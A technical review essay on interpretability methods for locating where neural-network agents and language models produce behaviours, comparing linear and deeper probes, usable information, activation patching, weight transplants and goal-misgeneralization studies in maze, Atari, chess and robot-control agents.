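The reason is the same as in the two-row game. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained another copy of the network and found that linear heads could predict the owner of each disc with over 97 per cent accuracy and whose turn it was with over 99 per cent. A disc is black if it is Black's turn and the disc is "mine", or if it is White's turn and the disc is "yours". Colour therefore depends on whether two features match, which no weighted sum can compute.

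The deeper heads probably computed the colours themselves. They can't have done much more, because on an untrained network they were hardly better than linear heads. The trained network had already computed the position from the list of moves, which is the hard part. It had little need to compute colours, since the rules for a legal move are the same for both players.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network used what their heads had found. They changed the owner of a disc by adding the corresponding vector from a linear head to the network's activations, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the change. Li and colleagues had obtained a similar result with their deeper heads, but only by adjusting the activations repeatedly with gradient descent. *Linear Latent World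 Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports that linear heads succeed with "mine" and "yours", even on a single-layer version of the network.

Nanda and colleagues concluded that a label that seems natural to a person may not match how a network divides up its task. In their hypothetical example, a network computing gravity has a neuron that encodes the square of a distance. Someone looking for the distance would call the representation nonlinear, even though it is linear in the squared distance.

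It makes sense to try labels defined from the agent's point of view before deciding that a linear head has failed. For instance, a maze agent may have no feature for the cheese's column but have one for whether the cheese is to its left. Each extra set of labels is another chance to get a good score by luck, so a researcher should confirm the best-scoring set on episodes not used to choose it.

### Heads that compare two places

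Some heads are more expressive than a linear head but less general than a deeper one. If the rows in the two-row game were coded as −1 and 1, the product ab would be 1 when a and b match and −1 when they differ, so a head that can multiply two features would solve the problem without a hidden layer.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used such a head on the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. They ran the network without the engine's usual search, so it chose a move from the current position in one pass. Its activations contain 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. To test whether the network had already worked out the player's next move after the opponent's reply, they trained the head to predict that later move's destination square, given the immediate move's destination square.

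Write h(y) for the activations at a candidate square y, and h(t) for those at the immediate move's landing square t. The head's score for y is:

(U h(y)) · (V h(t)) + c

The trained matrices U and V each reduce 768 numbers to 32, the dot stands for multiplying the two results entry by entry and adding the products, and c is a constant. A softmax over all 64 squares then gives the probabilities. The head is called bilinear because its score is linear in the activations at either square when those at the other stay fixed. It has about 49,000 weights.

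A linear head with the same inputs would score each candidate square y as w · h(y) + v · h(t) + c. The second term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels in the softmax. The head would therefore rank the candidates in the same order whatever the activations at t were, so it could not learn which square goes with the immediate move.

The bilinear head reached 92 per cent accuracy after the twelfth of the network's 15 layers, while the same kind of head reached only 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, so the result applies to positions where looking ahead is especially useful.

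The head has this form because the researchers had already found a component in the twelfth layer that computes a score of the same form. The component seemed to pass information from the later move's square to the immediate move's square, and the score sets how much it passes. Basing the head on a mechanism already inside the network is more informative than adding hidden layers until the head performs better.

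Linear heads may also have failed on a language-model agent because of how they combine their inputs. Researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, find its way through grid mazes, and trained heads to predict what each square contained. Deeper heads were right about 70 per cent of the time and linear heads about 39 per cent. The researchers took this as a sign that the model may represent the maze nonlinearly. But the deeper heads received the row and column of the square as well as the model's activations. If the linear heads had the same input, a square's row and column could only add the same amounts to their scores in every maze. The linear heads would then have failed even if the activations contained a perfect map in linear form.

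### How much does extra depth help?

Research on images has directly compared linear and deeper heads. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained networks to fill in photographs with 75 per cent of each image hidden, then tested how well the learned features could be used to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their main network had 24 blocks, each with one part that exchanges information between regions of the image and another that processes each region separately through a hidden layer.

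| What they trained for the new task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A linear head only | 73.5% |
| The head and the hidden-layer part of the last block | 79.1% |
| The head and the whole last block | 81.0% |
| The whole network | 84.9% |

Most of the gain from retraining the last block came from its hidden-layer part, which He and colleagues likened to a deeper head. In a standard block of this width, that part has about eight times as many weights as the linear head, and training used more than a million labelled photographs. Some of the gain could therefore be new learning rather than better use of the old features.

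Comparing the masked autoencoder with a second network helps with this problem. MoCo v3, trained by a different method, scored higher with a linear head. Once He and colleagues retrained one or more blocks, the masked autoencoder did better every time, so relying on the linear head would have meant choosing the wrong network. Both networks had the same blocks retrained on the same data, so the difference between them must come from what they had learned before. *Contrastive Masked Autoencoders are Stronger Vision Learners* (2022) reports the same reversal for a later version of the masked autoencoder, which beat MoCo v3 by 3.8 percentage points with one retrained block.

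In another experiment, He and colleagues varied the depth of the separate decoder that turned the encoder's features back into pixels during the original training. A linear head on the encoder reached 73.5 per cent when the decoder had eight blocks, but only 65.5 per cent when it had one. After fine-tuning of the whole network, however, the two encoders were almost equal, at 84.9 and 84.8 per cent.

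He and colleagues argue that the last few layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstructing pixels. If the decoder is shallow, the encoder's own last layers do some of the reconstruction, which makes their features harder for a linear head to use. If this is right, a low linear score at a layer may reflect how the network divides reconstruction between layers, rather than a lack of useful features in the encoder as a whole.

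Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that retraining one layer can give most of the benefit of retraining several. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, they looked for a way to detect requests for help with biological weapons using little compute. They tried linear heads on a language model's activations and also retrained copies of its final layers. The best linear heads did about as well as a separate classifier that needs about 2 per cent of the main model's compute. One retrained layer did about as well as a classifier that needs 25 per cent. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further gain.

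But the retrained layer had two other advantages. It could gather information from the whole prompt, while each linear head used one set of activations at a time or an average. Its input also included a question asking whether the prompt was harmful. One linear head had a similar question and did no better than the best linear head without one, so the question alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

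In networks that model games, making the head deeper has sometimes made little difference. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studied two networks that learn to predict the next frames of an Atari game, so that an agent can practise on the predictions. IRIS is a transformer, and DIAMOND has an encoder, a narrow middle and a decoder. Zhang trained linear heads and heads with two hidden layers to predict positions and scores from 10,000 frames of each game.

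In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, the deeper heads raised the best r² for the ball's horizontal position from 0.85 to 0.91 in IRIS and from 0.81 to 0.91 in DIAMOND. For its vertical position, r² started at about 0.58 and rose by only 0.01 in IRIS and 0.06 in DIAMOND. Linear and deeper heads both predicted the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly. In Pong, no gain exceeded 0.03. These results support the use of linear heads, at least for simple quantities such as positions. Extra depth hardly improved the modest r² for the ball's vertical position in Breakout, so a weak head is probably not the explanation for that result.

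The exception was a layer in DIAMOND's decoder, where a linear head had an r² of −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout and a deeper head had 0.91. A linear sweep would show the ball's position becoming readable in the middle of the network and then disappearing, even though it was still there. Zhang attributes this to connections that bypass the middle and mix in information from earlier layers. A negative r² means that the head did worse than predicting the average every time, often because it has overfitted its training data, so part of the gap may come from how Zhang fitted the linear heads. In Pong, a linear head on the same layer reached 0.95.

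Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, also found that linear heads were often sufficient. They used the activations of OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, to predict how the model's own encoding of the scene would change over the next 1 to 30 steps. Linear heads did better than predicting the average in 61 of 64 combinations of layer, time span and task set, and deeper heads did so in 62.

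By contrast, *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* reports poor results for linear heads on ordinary game-playing agents. Features from agents trained with PPO for 50 million frames did worse than those from the other encoders in the comparison. The paper links this to earlier arguments that such agents have trouble encoding the high-level state of a game, though it calls the results preliminary. Since the paper tested these agents only with linear heads, nonlinear storage of the state could also explain the result. Repeating the test with deeper heads, on both the trained agents and untrained copies, would help decide between the two explanations.

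### From total information to usable information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always use the best-performing head they can find, however complex it is. They studied language models, but the argument applies to any network. They treat a readout test as a way to estimate how much information the features R contain about a label T:

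I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label without the features and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains with them. Nobody can calculate H(T|R) directly for a real network, but the cross-entropy of any head gives an upper limit:

cross-entropy = H(T|R) + D

D measures how far the head's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. H(T) minus the head's cross-entropy is therefore a lower bound on the information, and the head with the lowest cross-entropy gives the best estimate. In the two-row game, H(T) is 0.693 nats, or one bit. The linear head's loss is also 0.693, so its estimate is zero. The deeper head's loss approaches zero, so its estimate approaches the true value of one bit. On this view, a linear head has no special status and is often a poor estimator.

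Pimentel and colleagues then showed that this reasoning undermines the method itself. As Alain and Bengio had noted, a layer can't contain more information about an image than the layer below it. If the encoder also gives every image different features, those features are in principle enough to reconstruct the image, so no information is lost. A perfect head would then get the same score at every layer, and often on an untrained network too. Its score would depend on the game, not on the agent. In CoinRun, for example, the coin's pixels almost certainly change some features slightly. A perfect head could use those changes to find the coin even if the agent's own later layers never could.

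They concluded that researchers should measure how easy information is to extract, but they didn't propose a measure. They also rejected the usual worry that a powerful head might learn the task itself, because in terms of total information, learning a task is no different from finding its answer in the features. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied that the distinction also holds in information theory.

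Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a measure that takes the limits of the head into account. The researcher first chooses a family V of permitted heads, such as all linear ones. The usable information that features X provide about a label Y is:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any head in the family V can reach using the features, and H_V(Y) is the lowest that any can reach without them. The difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X), is the V-information. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains suitable linear heads for a numerical label, it equals r² multiplied by the label's variance, up to a constant. The r² scores for AlphaZero and the Atari world models therefore already measure linearly usable information.

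Usable information can increase from one layer to the next, which fits Alain and Bengio's account of why later layers are better for classification. Xu and colleagues compare the increase to decrypting a message. In the two-row game, a linear head gets zero bits about the right move from the features a and b, while a deeper head gets one bit. After a layer that computes |a − b|, a linear head also gets one bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of total information but very little usable information.

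On this view, saying that a layer contains the goal's position is incomplete until the researcher specifies a family of heads. For locating the source of an agent's behaviour, a natural choice is heads with the same architecture as the agent's layers above the frozen ones, since those layers have to use the features. The researcher can then train both a head of this kind and a linear head at every layer. If the linear head fails where the other succeeds, the information is in a form that the agent's later layers could use but a single weighted sum could not.

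Larger families of heads are harder to fit. Xu and colleagues' upper bound on the estimation error grows with the flexibility of the heads and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as much data. In Pimentel and colleagues' experiments, a language model's features seemed to contain less information about parts of speech than a simpler encoding of single words did for several languages. Their theory rules this out, but the heads had too little data to get close to the ideal. A deeper head can also fail because its training gets stuck, which can't happen with a linear one.

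A researcher can always blame a failure on the head and try a bigger one, so this view is testable only if the researcher decides beforehand which heads to try and what counts as failure. As more suitable heads fail, a weak head becomes a less plausible explanation.

A linear head's failure can also be informative in itself. The last layer of most policy networks is linear, so if no linear head on the CoinRun agent's final hidden layer can predict which move leads to the coin, retraining the last layer alone can't correct the agent. If a deeper head on an earlier layer predicts the coin's position much better than the same head on an untrained encoder, training has made the coin easier to find, and a repair could start by retraining the layers after that one.

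## The view that only interventions can show where a behaviour is produced

A good score in a readout test shows that a layer contains the information, but the agent's own later layers may not use that information. Researchers who hold this view conclude that locating a behaviour requires changing something inside the network and seeing whether the agent acts differently.

Suppose an agent like the one in CoinRun has an encoder with two features. The first, c, is +1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The second, r, gives the direction of the end of the level in the same way. The agent's head moves it right when 0 × c + 1 × r is positive and left when it is negative. A new linear head trained on these features can predict the coin's direction perfectly from c, but changing c has no effect on the agent's move, whereas changing r reverses it.

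### Information that goes unused

Rhyming couplets provide a clear example. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave language models the first line of a couplet and let them write the second. They trained linear heads to predict the word that would end the second line, using the activations at the line break about eight tokens (words or parts of words) earlier. In the largest model of each of three families, these heads predicted the word clearly better than heads that used activations at the start of the new line.

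To find out whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a prompt with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line then took the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never did, whichever layer Ma and Rui changed. Those two models relied throughout on the last word of the first line. Information about the rhyme may collect at the line break simply because the network attends to the word before it, even if no later computation uses that information. The 63 per cent figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 78, but the gap between Gemma and the other two models is much larger than that uncertainty.

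Even when a system uses its features, readout scores may not predict how well it acts. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, studied simulated robots that plan with a learned model. The system encodes a picture of the goal and predicts the features each candidate sequence of actions would lead to. It then carries out the sequence whose predicted features are closest to the goal's. Success therefore depends on the distances between features as well as what they contain.

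For example, suppose plan A would leave a block 1 cm above its target and plan B would leave it 3 cm to the right. If the encoder multiplies vertical distances by ten, plan A ends up 10 units from the goal and plan B only 3, so the planner chooses plan B, the worse plan. A linear head could still recover both distances exactly by dividing the vertical one by ten.

Wang and colleagues trained four versions of such a system to push a block into position. Linear heads predicted the state of the scene and the right actions about equally well from all four, with r² differing by at most 0.03, but success rates ranged from 49.3 to 92.7 per cent. The version with the standard training objective did worst. The best version also learned to predict which action had led from one frame to the next and which action a demonstrator had taken towards the goal.

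In the improved versions, the planner's ranking of candidate plans agreed better with their real outcomes, with a rank correlation of about 0.41 compared with 0.28. Better ranking can't fully explain the improvement, because a version trained on only the first of the two extra predictions had a correlation of 0.42 but succeeded just 64 per cent of the time. Each version was also trained only once, for a single pass through the data. With longer training the best version reached 98.7 per cent, against a published 96 per cent for the standard one, so the extra predictions seem mainly to have made learning faster. Even so, it was impossible to tell from the readout scores after the first pass which system worked.

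### Zeroing, resampling and transplanting

The simplest intervention is zeroing. At every move, the researcher sets the activations of a chosen channel, region or layer to zero, and the later layers compute the action from what is left. The researcher then compares whole episodes with and without the change. A drop in performance suggests that the agent needed that part of the network. But if zero is an abnormal value for those activations, performance may drop only because the later layers process unfamiliar input poorly.

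Resampling, also called activation patching, avoids much of this problem by using values that the network produces in ordinary play. To test whether some activations carry the position of the cheese, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Run the network on a maze, A, and record its move.
2. Run it on a second maze, B, with the cheese in a different place, and store the activations in question.
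3. Run it on A again, overwrite those activations with the stored ones, and let the later layers finish the computation.
4. Compare the new move with the original one.
5. Repeat with a third maze, C, which has different walls from A but the cheese in the same place.

If the activations affect the agent only through the cheese's position, the values from B should often change its move and those from C never should. Comparing B with C therefore helps show whether the effect is specific to the cheese. The Sokoban steering test changes activations in a third way, by adding a vector to them.

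A weight transplant changes the network itself. The researcher fine-tunes a copy of the agent on a new reward and measures how far each weight has moved. The weights that moved most go into the original agent, which then plays under the new reward without further training. If w is an original weight and v the same weight after fine-tuning, the transplanted agent has

w + m(v − w)

where m is 1 for the selected weights and 0 for the rest. Repeating this with more and more weights shows how few are enough to bring over the new behaviour.

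### Channels in the maze network

Mini and colleagues picked out by eye 11 of the 128 channels halfway through the maze network whose values seemed to follow the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced these channels' values with values from other mazes and recorded the most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the new values came from mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and in 11 per cent when they came from mazes with the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's moves mostly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

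The contrast was weaker in a second test, which covered every open square in 30 mazes. Resampling the 11 channels changed move probabilities by an average of 1.26 per cent when the values came from mazes with the cheese in a random place, and by 0.88 per cent when they came from mazes with the cheese in the same place. Resampling 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.5 to 0.6 per cent in both conditions. The averages may be so small because on most squares only one direction makes sense, wherever the target is.

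Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse by setting one activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked better for places near the route to the top-right corner than for places far from it.

They measured success as the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to the chosen square, which made long and short paths comparable. In small mazes the score averaged 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they had not found.

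Some of their interventions worked in only one direction. They computed the difference between the activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, often as if the cheese were hidden, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the mouse to that corner, but subtracting it did not repel the mouse. The vectors clearly affect the mouse's choice, but adding and subtracting them doesn't simply raise and lower its attraction to each target.

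In *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, Betley found the direction channels in the last convolutional layer by comparing two mazes that differed by a single wall, which determined whether the way to the cheese was up or right. Channel 121 differed most between the two mazes, and its total activation was high when the cheese was up, at least when the cheese was in the top-right region used in training.

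Betley then collected 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the training region and 1,000 with it elsewhere, all with channel 121 high at the fork between the two routes. In the first set, the route to the cheese led up in 99.5 per cent of mazes, and the mouse went up in 99.7 per cent. In the second, the route to the cheese led up in only 39 per cent, but the mouse still went up in 95 per cent. The final layers apparently respond to a high value in the same way in both cases, but the value reliably indicates the direction of the cheese only when the cheese is in the training region.

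To test whether channel 121 pushes the mouse upwards, Betley placed the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes and zeroed the channel. The mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of mazes, up from 40 per cent. In 15.7 per cent of mazes it found the cheese only with the channel zeroed, and in 3.5 per cent only with the channel intact. This shows that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, but zeroing it isn't a general repair. Betley chose a position for the cheese that rarely requires going up, and the same change would probably do harm where the mouse needs to go up.

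Together, the two studies suggest that the corner takes priority over the cheese somewhere between the cheese-tracking channels halfway up the network and the direction channels in the last convolutional layer. The mechanisms that Mini and colleagues did not find could complicate this account.

The decision doesn't depend on channel 121 alone either. Betley zeroed 16 important channels at once in the original test maze. Many of the move probabilities changed, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese rather than the corner. He thinks many components each push the mouse towards either the cheese or the corner, and the last layers add up the pushes. He guessed that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and that later training never fully removed this habit. That would fit Brown and Young's finding that preferences from an earlier stage of training persist.

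### Goals without channels of their own

The maze has only one kind of target, whereas the maze game Heist has several. In Heist, the agent collects up to three coloured keys in a fixed order, opens the matching locks and reaches a gem. In 2026, researchers studied a smaller network trained on this game by making the agent walk the same corridor with a different object at the end each time. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to every object, and none was reserved for a single one. Their activity followed almost the same pattern over time for each object, but at a different average level.

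With no locks in the way, the agent normally went for the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one of these layers, it went for the green key first 94 per cent of the time. Their explanation is that the network marks places the agent has yet to visit with strongly negative values, which return towards zero as the agent collects objects. Raising every value therefore makes the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone.

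In a more direct test, the researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of a cross-shaped maze, and the agent always went to the fourth. Zeroing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to keep it out of an arm, whichever object was there. The researchers could control which key the agent went for, but a search for a "green key channel" would have failed in this network. Most of their results come from a single saved version of the network, so other agents may handle several targets differently.

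The same study found a mismatch between decoding and steering. Linear heads on the first convolutional layer identified the current target 20 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 98 per cent in a later layer. But constant offsets at the first layer sent the agent to the gem in up to 50 per cent of trials, compared with only 3 per cent at the later one. The heads may have failed at the first layer partly because of the labels or fitting, since some single channels there detected particular objects with over 90 per cent accuracy. Even so, the readout scores would have been a poor guide to where to steer the agent towards the gem.

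*Searching for Goals* describes an agent in which intervening on activations failed but transplanting weights worked. The agent, a transformer with about 5 million weights, plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. Linear heads on the agent's activations predicted its likely subgoals accurately. Heads on the raw observation did just as well, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the next subgoal obvious. Adding the activation heads' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

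The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the agent for 50 million steps, each on a single reward such as killing cows or collecting coal. They copied the most-changed weights into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 per cent of the total, were enough for the original agent to earn as much of the new reward as the fully fine-tuned copy.

These weights may not be where the agent keeps its goals. The fine-tuning included a heavy penalty on changes to the weights, which probably helped to concentrate the change in a few of them. The transplant also shows only where a new preference can go, and the old one may be somewhere else. The researchers call the evidence inconclusive. They think fine-tuning strengthened reflexes the agent already had, such as attacking a nearby cow, and they found no sign of a general mechanism that could be directed at any goal.

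### Is there one place to find?

All these methods look for a part of the network that matters more than the rest. Suppose instead that two channels, u and v, both equal 1 when the agent should go up, and that it goes up whenever u + v is at least 1. Zeroing either channel alone changes nothing, but zeroing both stops the agent from going up. Someone who tested the channels one at a time would conclude that neither was involved.

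In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) took trained image classifiers and reset one layer at a time to its weights from before training, without retraining the network. Resetting some layers, which they called critical, reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting others, which they called ambient, hardly mattered. In a 152-layer network, resetting a typical block raised the error from 8.54 to only 8.74 per cent. But resetting all the ambient layers together did serious damage, so each was dispensable only while the others kept their trained weights. With a different grouping, they could reset about half the layers at once with much less damage.

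How far a layer's weights moved in training did not show whether the layer was critical. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical. The other layers could be returned to their starting weights without much harm, but giving any of them new random weights reduced accuracy to chance. The trained first layer evidently depended on the particular random weights above it. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) uses the same kind of reset to compare agents trained with and without random variation in their simulated surroundings.

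Even a successful intervention on activations may not show which layer to retrain. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that the language model GPT-J completed correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of resampling. For example, a model may give "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the next word after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few layers at a time and measures how much of the probability returns.

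They then edited the weights of different layers, one layer at a time, to make the model give a false answer. If facts were easiest to change where tracing located them, the tracing results should have correlated with how well the edits worked. At the sixth layer the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. Edits to early to middle layers worked well regardless of which fact was being changed.

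Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit in one layer can override information that the network adds in others. They conclude that where a network carries a fact and where to change it are separate questions, not that tracing is wrong. This result may not carry over from single facts to an agent's habit of running to a corner. If it does, it counts against the idea that a fault is easiest to correct in the layers where it arises, and selective fine-tuning and resampling could point to different layers without either being mistaken.

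Robot-control agents show a similar flexibility. In *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a model with 18 layers that process images and instructions and 18 that produce actions. They used reinforcement learning to train one layer at a time, together with two helper networks that adjust and evaluate the proposed actions, and froze the other layers. Training any one of several late action layers worked about as well as training all 36 layers together. On one task, final success rates ranged from 88 to 95 per cent when the trained layer was an action layer and from 49 to 93 per cent when it was one of the others.

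If training any one of several layers can improve a behaviour, success with one of them doesn't show that the behaviour is produced there. Training one layer also changes what other layers compute. Later layers, though frozen, began to draw more on the planned actions and less on the written instructions because their input had changed.

When the whole network is free to change, reinforcement learning tends to make small changes in nearly every layer. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared language models before and after such training and found that only 5 to 30 per cent of the weights had changed, spread about evenly over almost all layers. Retraining only those weights, with the others frozen, produced a nearly identical model.

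Rounding partly explains why so few weights change. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), this format loses any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size, so a weight of 0.5 would have to move by about 0.002 before its stored value changed. The paper cites earlier work in which no weights stayed unchanged when training used 32-bit numbers throughout.

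Rounding alone can't explain the difference from supervised fine-tuning, though. Reinforcement learning also makes smaller updates, so rounding erases more of them. With a count designed for the 16-bit format, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) finds that 36 to 92 per cent of weights stay the same after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning.

Small weight changes spread evenly across layers can still have a large effect. In one recent experiment on a language model with half a billion weights, reinforcement learning changed the weights by about 0.03 per cent on average, almost equally in every layer. The resulting change in activations grew with depth, from almost nothing at the input to about 25 per cent in the last layer. Random weight changes of the same size altered activations in the deep layers by roughly a hundredth as much. This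 was a single run on simple arithmetic, but it illustrates why the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its importance.

Other studies find clearer differences between layers. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most of the updates fall in the intermediate layers, and that more weights change as training continues. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) intervened on the layers of models that answer questions about images, dividing them into early, middle and late thirds. Transplanting the middle and late layers from a model trained by reinforcement learning into its predecessor improved the predecessor's reasoning. Freezing the middle or late third during reinforcement learning removed most of the gains, while freezing the early third had a much weaker effect.

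These results are compatible with those of Mukherjee and colleagues, because changed weights can be spread evenly even when the important changes are not. They are harder to reconcile with the robot experiments, where one trainable layer was enough, and the tasks and training methods differ too much to say why. The region Li, Li and Zhou found also covers two thirds of the network, so it locates the behaviour much less precisely than a channel or a layer would.

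### How interventions mislead

Critics of this view reply that interventions can also produce errors. A false positive can occur when the researcher pushes activations outside their normal range. In the Heist network, most of the successful edits to a single position needed values more extreme than 99.9 per cent of those in ordinary play, so the agent may have responded through a route it never normally uses. The experiment that zeroed whole arms of the maze is better evidence, because zero is a normal value in that network. In the maze network, zero is sometimes outside the normal range. Betley noted that one of the 16 channels he zeroed normally ranges from about 20 to 55, so he considered the test poor.

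Resampling reduces this risk but does not remove it. Each stored value is normal on its own, but cheese activations from one maze combined with wall activations from another may form a pattern that no real maze produces. This could explain some of the 11 per cent of cases in which Mini and colleagues changed the mouse's move even though the cheese was in the same place.

False negatives occur when the network has backup pathways, as in the example with u and v. After Ma and Rui had located the rhyme at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, they looked for the attention components that bring it there from the previous word. Replacing the output of any single component had no measurable effect, and neither did replacing the outputs of the two or three that attended most strongly to the rhyming word. When they replaced five, the second line took the other rhyme 46 per cent of the time, compared with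 63 per cent when they replaced all the activations at the line break. Testing one component at a time would have suggested that none of them was involved. But there are too many possible groups to test them all, and Ma and Rui needed the attention scores to choose which components to combine.

Interventions alone also can't settle the question about the CoinRun agent. If a researcher resamples the encoder's activations from a copy of the level with the coin somewhere else, the agent will keep running to the right whether its encoder fails to represent the coin or its head ignores it. A readout test can tell these cases apart, because a suitable head can find the coin only if the encoder represents it. If the encoder does represent it, the intervention shows that the agent doesn't use that information.

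## Did the frozen layers or the new head do the work?

A new head's success on frozen layers is evidence about those layers only if the head would have failed without what they had learned. A deeper head might succeed without that learning, since it has hidden layers of its own to train. Even a linear head can learn a lot by itself when the frozen layer has thousands of features.

### How much can a linear head memorise?

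A linear head on d features can fit any labelling of d + 1 recorded frames, even a random one, as long as the frames don't all lie on one flat surface (a line for two features, a plane for three). The frames form the rows of a square matrix X, with a last column of ones for the head's constant. When they don't all lie on one flat surface, X has an inverse, and the weights X⁻¹y reproduce any list of labels y exactly. The two-row game has two features, so a linear head can fit any three of its four cases and fails only when it has to fit all four.

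A linear head on Norton's 3,136 features can fit 3,137 frames even if their labels are random. With 6,274 frames, it can still fit half of all possible two-way labellings. Halfway up the maze network, where there are 32,768 features, a linear head is guaranteed to fit 32,769 frames. Bush and colleagues used much smaller heads on the Sokoban agent. Each takes 32 numbers as input, which guarantees a fit to only 33 examples, and was trained on 3,000 episodes, so memorisation can't explain the heads' scores.

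Accuracy on the training frames means little until the frames far outnumber the features, counting nearly identical neighbouring frames as one. The usual penalty on large weights makes random labels harder to fit, because fitting them means giving different answers to frames that look almost the same, which usually takes large weights.

Testing on held-out episodes can show that a head has memorised its training frames, but not that it has learned the task itself, because what it learned also works on new episodes. Norton put a linear head on an encoder with random, untrained weights and trained the head to predict an expert's moves in Pong from about 155,000 frames. The head was right 90.9 per cent of the time, even with a penalty strong enough that it used only 1,091 of the 3,136 features.

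### Playing Atari on untrained features

Norton's main experiment tested behaviour with the same kind of encoder. He gave the three convolutional layers random weights, froze them, and used PPO to train the about 205,000 weights in the fully connected layers and heads above them. For comparison, he trained the whole network with the same settings. The games were Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Freeway.

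In many runs, the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of using its new choice, so that the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a fixed sequence of moves. For the Pong agents below, these repeats were phased in as their scores improved. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

| Game | Frozen random encoder | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, with repeats | 14.1, 18.4, 18.7 | 14.4, 20.5, 20.6 |
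| Breakout, no repeats | 221, 303, 351 | 388 |
| Breakout, with repeats | 49, 53, 63 | 298 |
| Freeway | 20.8 to 22.7 | 21.8 to 33.8 |

Two of the three Pong agents with random encoders scored within about two points of the best fully trained ones. In the first fully connected layer, the three agents used only 5, 7 and 11 of the 64 units, while the trained agents used all 64. When Norton zeroed the units in use, every agent's score fell to −21.

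A large head can reach 18.7 on Pong even when the frozen encoder beneath it is random and has learned nothing. Random convolutions keep most of the image, and Pong depends on only about five quantities, such as the positions of the ball and the paddle, so a head with 205,000 weights can learn the rest from reward. If a researcher froze a trained encoder, retrained the same head and got the same score, they could conclude only that the encoder lets the relevant information through, which is true of most encoders. To conclude that it had learned anything about Pong, they would need to show that it did better than a random one.

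Random encoders did fall short in several ways:

- Most of them failed. Only about 3 of 20 passed a screening test after 10 million steps of Pong with gradually introduced repeats, so the scores in the table show what is possible rather than what is typical. Training the encoder was unreliable too, since only 2 of 14 such agents reached expert level.
- They learned slowly. In Pong without repeats, agents with random encoders needed between 45 and 125 million steps to draw level with their opponent. Trained agents needed fewer than 5 million.
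- They depended on the training software. With a second implementation of PPO, the frozen Pong agents that Norton analysed still lost more points than they won, while a trained one scored 19.7.
- They did badly in Breakout with repeats. Training with the full rate of repeats from the start failed altogether, and introducing them gradually led to scores of about 55, compared with 298 for a trained agent.

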